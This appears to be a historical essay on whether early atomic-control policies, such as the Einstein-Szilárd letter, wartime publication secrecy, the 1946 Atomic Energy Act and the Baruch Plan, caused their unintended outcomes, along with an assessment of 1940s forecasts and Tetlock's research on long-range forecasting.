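Nobody can observe the chance of a war that did not happen, but historians can often find out who reacted to a policy, what they did and what reasons they gave. Several early attempts to control atomic weapons had, or seem to have had, results that the people behind them did not want. The records are good enough to check how far the attempts caused those results.

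### Why well-meant policies go wrong

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of why actions have effects that people did not expect. Sometimes people know too little. Sometimes they make an error, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they never consider the later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may feel that a basic value requires the act, whatever its consequences. Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, for example, grew rich and so weakened the way of life they were trying to honor. Finally, a public prediction can defeat itself. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organize, which slowed that process.

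Merton wrote about consequences that the actor did not anticipate. In the atomic cases, someone had usually given a warning, but the people in charge were often busy with something more urgent. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) give an example in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, their study of the years 1943 to 1951. Stimson set out the problem of postwar control clearly in April 1945, but policymakers gave it little serious thought afterwards because they had to end the war with Japan, set up the United Nations and rebuild Europe.

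In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Robert Jervis concentrated on how other people react to a policy. Oil tankers with double hulls may not spill less oil, because companies that have to buy costlier ships may spend less on other safety measures, and captains who feel safer may go faster. It's therefore a mistake to compare single and double hulls as if everything else would stay constant. In atomic policy, the people reacting included Stalin, who had good reason to hide what he was doing.

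Stories about policies that backfire are also easy to make up. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman showed that opponents of the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state had all relied on the same three arguments, that a reform would worsen the problem it addressed (perversity), change nothing (futility) or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). Such claims can be true, but people make them so readily that they should have to show how the harm came about. Perversity and futility also contradict each other. If Britain was going to build a bomb whatever Congress did, Congress did not cause the British bomb. A reasonable test is whether the people who supposedly reacted to a policy mentioned it at the time, and whether they had already begun doing what they did before the policy existed.

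### Szilárd's warning to Roosevelt

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, drafted most of the letter that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In it they told Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it now controlled. They asked only for a person to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium, and help in finding money for experiments. Szilárd wanted American work on uranium as insurance against a German bomb.

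Germany never built an atomic bomb. Its officials decided in 1942 against the industrial effort a bomb would have required, and in November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. By then the Manhattan Project employed over a hundred thousand people, and the United States had another enemy to use the bomb against. The project was insurance against a German bomb, and although that threat never materialized, it left behind factories, a weapon and a government that had paid for both. In July 1945 Szilárd collected about seventy signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public surrender terms.

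The project also gave Soviet spies secrets to steal. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the project with the British team, passed on what he learned, and Stalin decided to copy the American process. Nobody advising Roosevelt in 1939 could reasonably have predicted this.

One can reply that the letter itself did little. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, did not deliver it until 11 October. Roosevelt then set up a committee, which found $6,000 for graphite and other supplies and made slow progress, according to Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962). The British did more to speed up American work. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that such a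 bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush took this finding to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt approved a much more serious effort.

This reply is convincing about the letter but less so about the fear of a German bomb behind it, which Frisch and Peierls shared. The United States would probably have built the bomb at about the same time without the letter. It might well have taken much longer if that fear had been absent, but nobody chose the fear as a policy.

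### The physicists' silence

In early 1939 Szilárd also asked other physicists, in New York and Paris, not to publish their measurements of the number of neutrons that fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published a figure in *Nature* in April. Within days, physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen wrote to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium. The timing suggests that open publication helped start the German project, though the Germans hardly depended on Paris for the idea, since Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin.

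The physicists had more success in 1940, when Gregory Breit arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that could hold them back. Nuclear scientists in the United States adopted secrecy themselves well before the Manhattan Project began, as Wu (1972) points out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, though governments usually get the blame for it.

The best-known claim for this silence is that it may have kept Germany from building a reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that sufficiently pure graphite would work, and Szilárd persuaded them not to publish. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured less pure graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many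 neutrons. The German project relied on heavy water instead. Nearly all of it came from one Norwegian plant, which the Allies sabotaged and bombed. In the popular version, the Germans would have noticed Bothe's error if they had seen Fermi's figure.

The historian Mark Walker gives a less dramatic account in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Wilhelm Hanle, one of the Göttingen physicists who had written to the authorities in 1939, realized that boron and cadmium in the graphite could explain Bothe's result, and he told the army office running the project. Officials there judged that pure enough graphite would cost too much in wartime and that Norwegian heavy water was the better choice. If Walker is right, the Germans lost little they needed through the silence. A published American figure might still have persuaded them that the expense was worthwhile. But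 a reactor would have been only a first step toward a bomb, and Germany never built the large plants that were also required.

The silence may have done harm elsewhere by alerting the Soviet Union to secret work on a bomb. Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium occasionally splits without a neutron hitting it. In early 1942, while serving in the air force at Voronezh, he looked through foreign journals in the university library for responses to this discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he told Stalin so in a letter.

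Flerov's letter passes part of the test, because he cited the silence as evidence at the time. It is much less clear that the letter changed Soviet policy. According to the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a source in London had given Soviet intelligence the British committee's findings by the autumn of 1941. Officials therefore had spies' reports as well as Flerov's warning when the Soviet government restarted uranium research in September 1942. The program stayed small for the rest of the war. Stalin launched a crash program only in August 1945, as Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor in 1946.

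The silence probably brought a small Soviet program forward by some months at most, and the spies might have done the same without it. This was not a perverse effect in the strict sense, because the physicists wanted to keep their results from Germany, and by 1942 the Soviet Union was an American ally.

Even so, a conspicuous gap can reveal what someone wants to hide, and this happened again in 1945. That August the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the science and organization behind the bomb. Even Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost and partly to define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected poisoning of the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and Groves had the passage removed from the second. Zaidi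 and Dafoe report that Soviet officials noticed the omission when they compared the editions and may have found it useful.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the British bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it illegal to share most information about atomic weapons with other countries. Britain had the most to lose, because it had merged its own program into the Manhattan Project. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Critics of the Act say Congress was trying to keep the weapon under American control, but instead pushed the United States' closest ally into building one.

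In August 1943, in an agreement signed at Quebec, Roosevelt and Churchill promised to cooperate on atomic energy, and a year later they extended the promise beyond the end of the war. Wu describes how this cooperation broke down. In November 1945 Truman agreed with the British and Canadian prime ministers on "full and effective cooperation". When the British pressed him in April 1946, he told them that the phrase covered only basic scientific information, not help with building production plants. He refused mainly because the agreement could not stay secret under the United Nations Charter, and public talks on international control were about to begin. The Act then outlawed the help Truman had already refused. The attempt to bring the bomb under international control thus helped to end the partnership with Britain.

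Secrecy made matters worse. Most policymakers did not know about the wartime agreement, and Truman ignored it when he found out. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it if its members had seen the agreement.

The timing is evidence against blaming the Act for the British bomb. Clement Attlee's government approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, four months before Truman's refusal and nearly eight months before he signed the Act. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British program, concluded in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) that no single threat or snub explained the decision to build a bomb. British leaders assumed, almost by instinct, that a great power must have one. A small group of ministers made the formal decision in January 1947.

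Some evidence points the other way. When several ministers balked at the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in October 1946, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin complained about how Byrnes had just talked to him and insisted that Britain have a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack" on top of it. In 1949 the two governments discussed an arrangement in which the United States would make most of the bombs and Britain would receive a share. The talks ended after the British police arrested Fuchs in early 1950, but they suggest that Britain might have settled for less independence if it had been guaranteed access to American weapons.

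Britain would probably have obtained the bomb anyway. The Act made the effort slower and more expensive, because British scientists had to repeat work that some of them had already done at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Congress relaxed the law in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The case that the Act wasted British effort is therefore much stronger than the case that it created a new atomic power.

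### The plans for international control

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American position on international control. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, was the only one who knew the subject well. He taught the others and did most of the drafting.

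In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the consultants unanimously rejected many people's first idea, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to catch anyone who cheated. Much of the process of making fuel for power stations is the same as that of making explosive for bombs, so a country with its own plants could switch from one to the other whenever it liked. Its neighbors would know this and would have only its word that it had not switched. Their suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programs of their own.

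Inspection also had practical problems. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments and accounts. Inspectors could not look for a process they had never heard of. Scientists good enough to do the job would not want it, because it would mostly be auditing and looking for bad faith.

The consultants therefore proposed that no country should do dangerous work. A new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, while countries could operate safer reactors under license. This would make inspection much easier, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, which would attract good scientists and keep it ahead of anyone who might cheat.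 Its plants would be spread across many countries, so that no country would have all of them if the system collapsed.

The plan relied on "denaturing", mixing in another isotope, which the consultants hoped would make reactor fuel very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists, and Groves, soon objected that this was impractical, and later experience has not supported the idea. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* openly acknowledged that any plan of control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, which the consultants thought would end anyway.

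Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added automatic punishment for violators that no Security Council veto could block. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a quite different proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
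|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The Authority owns the mines and runs the plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants but leaves more mining and refining to private industry | Countries keep their plants and promise not to make bombs |
| Inspection | Narrow, because only the Authority may do dangerous work | Free access for the Authority, with an early survey of uranium and thorium | A committee to work out ways of ensuring compliance |
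| Punishment | No detailed penalties | Swift penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto intact |
| American bombs | The Authority receives them at the end, with no date for stopping production | Production stops and disposal begins once control is working | Destruction within three months |

In July Gromyko rejected the American plan, both as a whole and in its parts. At the end of December ten of the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the abstentions amounted to a refusal. OSTI considers the plan to have failed by early 1947, although the Commission did not suspend its talks until November 1949.

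### Why the talks failed

The order of the steps was a serious problem. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium supplies. Baruch was asking to see both cards at once, after which the United States would decide whether to go on playing. Meanwhile, the Americans would keep their bombs, factories and bombers. *Pravda* similarly asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. But Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

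Better drafting would not have removed this difficulty. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, which the United States could have used to bomb them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

The argument over the veto was mostly a distraction. As Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out, the only real punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a Security Council veto could not stop other countries from fighting. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee admitted that all the great powers, including the United States, would strongly oppose giving up the veto over the use of their own troops. Wu cites the view that Baruch's insistence on removing the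 veto gave the Soviets the wrong reason to reject the plan, because the veto had little to do with controlling atomic energy.

Soviet cables show that Moscow did not simply refuse inspection. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his side appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet side on this point, and suggested proposing permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. In the Wilson Center post, Holloway does not conclude from this that either man thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticize Baruch while offering a reasonable-looking alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said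 he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

The Americans were not much keener. The United States was demobilizing fast and wanted atomic bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have helped. They think success would have required a very different world, and suggest several possibilities:

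- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They have equal conventional and atomic forces, which would make a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders care far more about the long run, or about the dangers of an arms race.
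- The United States stops the Soviet program by force or by threats.

Wu is more cautious and thinks it is hard to say whether changing one or more factors would have altered the result. Soviet governments disliked negotiating from a weaker military position, and Wu suggests that the Americans might have tried a different approach if they had known how hard Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.

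Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion seems right for the talks of 1946, since both governments had strong reasons to refuse and neither was willing to take the first serious risk. The conclusion is less secure for the earlier options, because Stalin's behavior after Hiroshima is only indirect evidence of how he would have answered an approach in 1944, before the United States had used the bomb. The Baruch Plan fits Hirschman's futility better than his perversity, since both countries continued their atomic programs during the talks much as they would have without them.

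### Zaidi and Dafoe's wider conclusions

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study to find lessons for other powerful technologies, including AI. They explain why the talks failed, but they also find it amazing that the talks got as far as they did. Proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is alarming enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. In 1946 the recent war, the new international organizations and the sudden fame of the atomic scientists all helped. Violent proposals, such as preventive war, also gained ground.

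Support for international control was broad but unreliable. Some supporters believed in it, but others had more immediate motives. Byrnes, for instance, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Stimson made his appeal just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials about to leave office may be good people to approach with idealistic plans, since they have less to lose. They also stress the support of "realists", who think mainly about national power. Realists held high positions and could make a proposal official, but they dropped it quickly once it required sacrifices. Baruch, for example, preferred no agreement to one that endangered the American lead. Advocates therefore need a wide coalition and someone able to hold it together. Byrnes's efforts in late 1945 suffered because he had left out powerful, skeptical members of Congress.

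Secrecy gave great power to the people who controlled information, and Groves used it freely. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium. The effort to buy up uranium was secret, so few people could challenge the estimate. Military planners also lacked information. In January 1946 one group drew up a plan to attack seventeen Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend that governments weigh any extension of secrecy carefully and bring a wide range of views, including those of technical experts, into major decisions.

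The public also influenced policy, but its views were easy to change and not very consistent. In September 1945, most Americans opposed sharing the atomic secret, yet 90 percent expected other countries to build the bomb soon. By October 1947, about 60 percent thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity, an error about as large as Groves's but in the opposite direction. Zaidi and Dafoe advise supporters of control to campaign for public opinion because their opponents will certainly do the same.

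Scientists wrote the most detailed proposal and were better than Groves at predicting the Soviet bomb. But they were outsiders in Washington and were often unprepared for events. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned opinion against cooperation, and Baruch's appointment took control of the plan away from them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts may achieve more by learning politics and finding allies than by doing slightly more technical work.

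Much of the policymaking was muddled. Truman chose Baruch largely to please Congress, gave him the power to shape policy and soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. The concurrent fight over the domestic Atomic Energy Act used up much of the energy scientists might have spent on the international plan.

Finally, cooperation carries risks. By negotiating, the Americans might have revealed how few bombs they had, weakened the bomb's value as a threat, or offended allies. Byrnes did offend Britain and France by bargaining directly with Moscow. The Soviet Union feared that openness would weaken its regime and help an attacker. Zaidi and Dafoe think supporters of cooperation should fully understand such risks so they can reduce them.

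"Why It Is Hard to Tell Whether a Policy Will Do Good in the Long Run" relies less on the outcome of this single case than on how people behaved along the way, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. Some of its conclusions are therefore much firmer than others. Many separate incidents show that secrecy produced bad estimates, but the claim that a better process would not have saved the talks rests on a judgment about events that never happened.

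### What documents can and cannot show

Archives are especially useful for learning about motives, because people tell their colleagues things they would not say in public. Molotov's cable to Stalin shows that he was responding to American criticism, whereas his speeches alone might suggest that the Soviet Union had come to believe in inspection. Such evidence used to be scarce. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum in an interview that he had to rely on official statements, opaque military writing and information from the American government until things began to open up in the late 1980s. Even now historians know the American side much better, which makes it easy to overestimate how much depended on Washington.

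Documents also show who gave a warning and when. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant told Stimson that other countries could catch up within about four years, and that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. Stimson gave Truman a similar warning nearly a year later. Dates can also rule out some explanations, such as the idea that the Atomic Energy Act caused Truman's refusal to help Britain, which came before the Act.

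Truman never made the offer Stimson wanted to make, so no archive contains Stalin's answer to it. Gromyko, who knew Stalin and took part in the talks, was certain about what Stalin would have done, but he was making an informed guess. Even if a new file showed that Stalin had seriously considered a bargain in the autumn of 1945, historians would still have to guess whether the two sides could have agreed on inspection and whether the Senate would have ratified the result.

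## Forecasts from the 1940s and the accuracy of long-range forecasts

We cannot find out how Stalin would have responded to an offer, but we can now check some of the predictions that scientists, generals and philosophers wrote down in the 1940s about what atomic weapons would lead to. If they could predict events decades ahead, an adviser in 1945 had better grounds for choosing a policy than the argument about cluelessness suggests.

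### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilárd and their chairman, the physicist James Franck, sent Washington a report on the political consequences of their work. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning and proposed showing it first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The project's authorities were so angry that a censor inked out some sentences. The advice rested on a chain of predictions, most of them definite enough to compare with what happened.

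| Prediction of June 1945 | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Without an agreement, an arms race begins by the morning after the first demonstration | Borne out | Stalin started his crash program in August 1945 |
| Other nations need three or four years to overcome the American head start | Borne out | The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima |
| They draw even in eight to ten years | Borne out for technology, wrong for numbers | The Soviet Union tested a large hydrogen bomb in 1955 but had about a tenth as many weapons |
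| Cornering the world's uranium will not prevent a race | Borne out | Soviet prospectors found enough, though the shortage slowed them |
| The American public might not support a surprise attack on a city | Wrong | In a Gallup poll that August, 85 percent approved |
| The first bombs may not break Japan's will to resist | Undecidable | Japan surrendered within a week, but the Soviet Union had also attacked |
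| Surprise use costs the United States the trust it needs for international control | Undecidable | The talks failed, but for many other reasons too |
| The arms race is likely to lead to war | Undecidable | No such war in eighty years, but the prediction had no date |

The scientists did best on matters close to their own work. They knew how good the Soviet physicists were, and they reasoned that a country covering a fifth of the world's land probably had large uranium deposits. Even in their own field, though, they underestimated how powerful bombs would become. They expected the bombs of 1955 to be a few times more destructive than the first ones, and Groves had told Stimson in April 1945 that a bomb might ultimately equal 100,000 tons of TNT. In March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb equal to about 15 million tons. The Interim Committee had heard on 31 May 1945 that a later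 type of bomb might reach 10 million to 100 million tons.

The recommendation depended mostly on the claim about trust, which nobody can check because nobody can repeat the 1946 talks without Hiroshima. If Stalin would have distrusted the United States just as much after a demonstration in the desert, the main reason for holding one disappears. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the talks had more than enough causes to fail, which suggests that Hiroshima mattered less than the scientists feared.

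Franck and his colleagues argued that even if international control was hopeless, the United States should keep the bomb hidden, because other countries would join the race more slowly if they were unsure it worked. They did not know how much Soviet spies had already reported. Still, Stalin waited until after Hiroshima to make the bomb an overriding priority, so the scientists may have been partly right. They also admitted that Congress might stop paying for a weapon nobody had seen, and that secret work might arouse distrust. Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found the recommendations unpersuasive (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

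### When the Soviet Union would have the bomb

Many people predicted how long the American atomic monopoly would last, and no prediction mattered more to American policy. The historian Michael Gordin collected most of the estimates below in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Those from Bush and Conant and from Franck's group come from their own reports. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949.

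| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Within about four years, so by 1948 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 at a peacetime pace |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965, depending on effort |
| Szilárd | October 1945 | About 1951 |
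| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| The physicist Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| The CIA | September 1948 | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Most of these forecasts predicted too late a date, and they did not improve much as the test came closer. Eleven months before it, the CIA's best guess was still almost four years off. Gordin points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 often said the same thing in 1947 and 1949, so their predicted date kept moving later. The "five years" figure also hid disagreement, because one forecaster might mean a working reactor, another a first test, and a third a stockpile large enough to fight with.

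People with more access to secrets tended to give later dates for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew that a secret buying effort had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and as an engineer he thought building the factories was the hard part. The physicists thought the hard part was the physics, which Soviet scientists could certainly do. According to Gordin, Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down. But he failed to allow for Stalin, who could force a ruined economy to put the bomb first, and who took industrial equipment from the countries his army had occupied. The physicists came closer to the right date partly because they ignored the difficulty of getting uranium and building factories.

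Self-interest also affected the estimates. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favored an early date for a Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which had reason to fear for its future, favored a late one. According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), only the Air Force got the date right. It is hard to know how much credit its forecast deserves, since the Air Force had a motive to predict an early date whether or not it was true.

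How much the errors mattered depends on the policy. Stimson's case for an early offer to Moscow was about as strong whether the monopoly lasted four years or fifteen, because it required only that the monopoly end eventually. Secrecy looked much better on Groves's estimate of twenty years than on Bush's of four. The date the monopoly would end was critical for people who wanted to use it to force an agreement.

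### The case for threatening war

Bertrand Russell made that case in public several times between 1945 and 1948. In a speech published in January 1948, which Perkins quotes, he suggested that the rest of the world should insist on international control of atomic energy "to the point of going to war". The argument needed several predictions:

- Without a world government, an atomic war would come sooner or later.
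- Faced with a threat of war, the Soviet government would very probably give way.
- If it refused, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", because only one side would have atomic bombs.
- The winners could then set up a world government strong enough to prevent later wars.

Russell thought waiting would be much worse. In October 1947, the press agency N.Z.P.A. reported, he told an audience in Amsterdam that if war came after Russia had a store of bombs, Russian troops would occupy the western part of the Continent, America would bomb it, and Russia would bomb Britain. His confidence that a threat would work came largely from the 1930s, when he had supported the appeasement of Hitler, a position he came to regret. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, notes that the comparison works only if Stalin's Russia was playing the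 part that Nazi Germany had played. Einstein also wanted a world government but would have set one up without the Russians and left it open for them to join.

Philosophers still argue about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that it did, whereas Blitz describes it as a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins distinguishes threatening a war one expects to avoid from threatening a war one expects to fight, and Russell moved from the first to the second. In 1947 he thought Soviet compliance highly probable, which made the policy look fairly humane. In March 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he offered no opinion on whether the Soviets would comply. In a private letter that May he reversed his prediction, writing, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", but he still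 endorsed the policy.

Russell's prediction of a short war was also weak. At the end of 1946 the United States still had only a few of the bombs its planners wanted. The size of the stockpile was secret, so Russell could not have known it, but he could have recognized that he lacked this information. Even Perkins, who defends him on most points, agrees that he did not have the facts right about whether such a war could be won.

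John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb, apparently wanted to attack the Soviet Union without threatening it first. In an obituary in *Life* in 1957, the journalist Clay Blair recalled him saying that if others proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The remark was recalled after his death, and we can learn little from it about the predictions behind it.

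A calculation with invented numbers shows why such intelligent people could find the argument compelling. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the Soviet Union refuses an ultimatum, and that the resulting war kills 20 million people. The expected death toll from issuing the ultimatum is then 6 million. Suppose also that a later war between two nuclear powers would kill 500 million. Waiting is worse than threatening if the chance of that later war is above 6/500, or 1.2 percent, and almost anyone in 1947 would have put it higher than that.

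But the calculation assumes that the ultimatum removes the later danger completely. If it reduced the danger by only a tenth, the chance of the later war would have to be above 12 percent. If it frightened a dozen other governments into starting secret programs, the danger might grow despite the 6 million deaths.

### Whether survival proves them wrong

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses the story of Russell and von Neumann to criticize the political leaders of the time, rather than to warn about clever people so certain that they were willing to start a terrible war that turned out to be unnecessary. Gwern's *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* retells the history of the atomic bomb as a story about the future. A country called Nacirema ("American" spelled backwards) has a terrible new technology, and a genius modeled on von Neumann proposes that its rival accept inspection or face destruction.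 The politicians do little, mostly out of inertia and self-interest, and the rival catches up in half the time the experts had predicted. Gwern admits that a plan for more war is a last resort and likely to fail, but complains that the leaders found no better plan, and takes this as a reason to doubt that leaders would deal well with dangerous AI.

One reader replied that the plan would have required inspectors in every research institution in every country, for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous, and a willingness to destroy anyone who resisted. Gwern thought this exaggerated the difficulty, because a bomb program needs large amounts of uranium and electricity and a few rare specialists, all of which inspectors can watch. Another reader doubted that Stalin would have believed the threat, since Saddam Hussein had not believed a similar one in 2003. Gwern answered that Hussein had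 a special reason to expect a bluff, because the United States needed Iraq as a counterweight to Iran. But Stalin would have had his own reasons to resist. Showing inspectors where his plants were would have been dangerous, and a first concession might have invited further demands.

The reader who objected to the inspectors also argued that doing nothing had turned out to be the right choice. Gwern replied that if it had been the wrong choice, nobody would be here to discuss it, and that winning the lottery does not show that buying tickets is a good policy.

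This is a fair objection, and we can estimate roughly how strong it is. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent. With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, it would have been about 92 percent. Eighty years without a nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only about 67 percent.

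Given this objection, we cannot use the later peace against Russell, but we can still judge his other predictions by what people knew at the time. By the spring of 1948 he no longer expected the threat to work, and he had never had good grounds for expecting a short war. His proposal looks like a bad bet for those reasons, whatever the yearly chance of a nuclear war really was.

### The air raids that Britain expected

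The estimates of the Soviet bomb were mostly too complacent, but forecasts of new weapons can also be far too alarming. The AI forecaster Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that before the Second World War, the British government expected more casualties from bombing in the first few weeks than Britain suffered in six years.

According to Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), British planners in 1937 expected a sixty-day attack to kill 600,000 people, or 10,000 a day, and injure 1.2 million. In the whole war, German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, as many as the planners had expected in six days. The planners had multiplied the tonnage they thought Germany could drop by 50 casualties per ton, a figure based on a small number of raids in the First World War.

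Erdil gives several reasons why the real figure was so much lower. Defenders shot down daytime bombers, nighttime bombers mostly missed their targets, and firefighters were better at putting out fires than anyone had expected. The forecast may also have saved some lives, because it led the government to move about 1.5 million people, most of them children, out of the cities in September 1939. It was therefore partly self-defeating, like the prediction by Marx that Merton discussed, which makes its accuracy hard to score.

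Patel objected that American firebombs killed 84,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in 1945, more than German bombing killed in Britain in the whole war. The British planners were therefore wrong about what the German air force could do in 1939 and 1940, but not about what bombing could do to a city. The Franck group's prediction of war gave no date, so it too might still come true. No general rule, such as halving every alarming forecast or doubling every calm one, would have corrected both the British planners and General Groves.

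### Tetlock's studies of expert judgment

Famous forecasts are poor evidence about forecasting in general, because people remember them for being strikingly right or wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers and then scoring them all. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered 284 experts, who mostly looked between one and five years ahead. Specialists did little better than well-informed people from other fields. They also had trouble beating predictions based only on the base rate, which is how often an event of that kind happens.

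Tetlock had also asked some of his participants to forecast much further ahead, and by 2022 the answers to the 25-year questions were known. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and thirty-four in 1997. For each of 21 countries or groups, they gave the chance that it would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those asked in 1997 also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. They spent about a minute on each country.

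The researchers used the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For comparison, they scored an imaginary forecaster who always gave the true base rate. This is a demanding standard because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen over the following 25 years.

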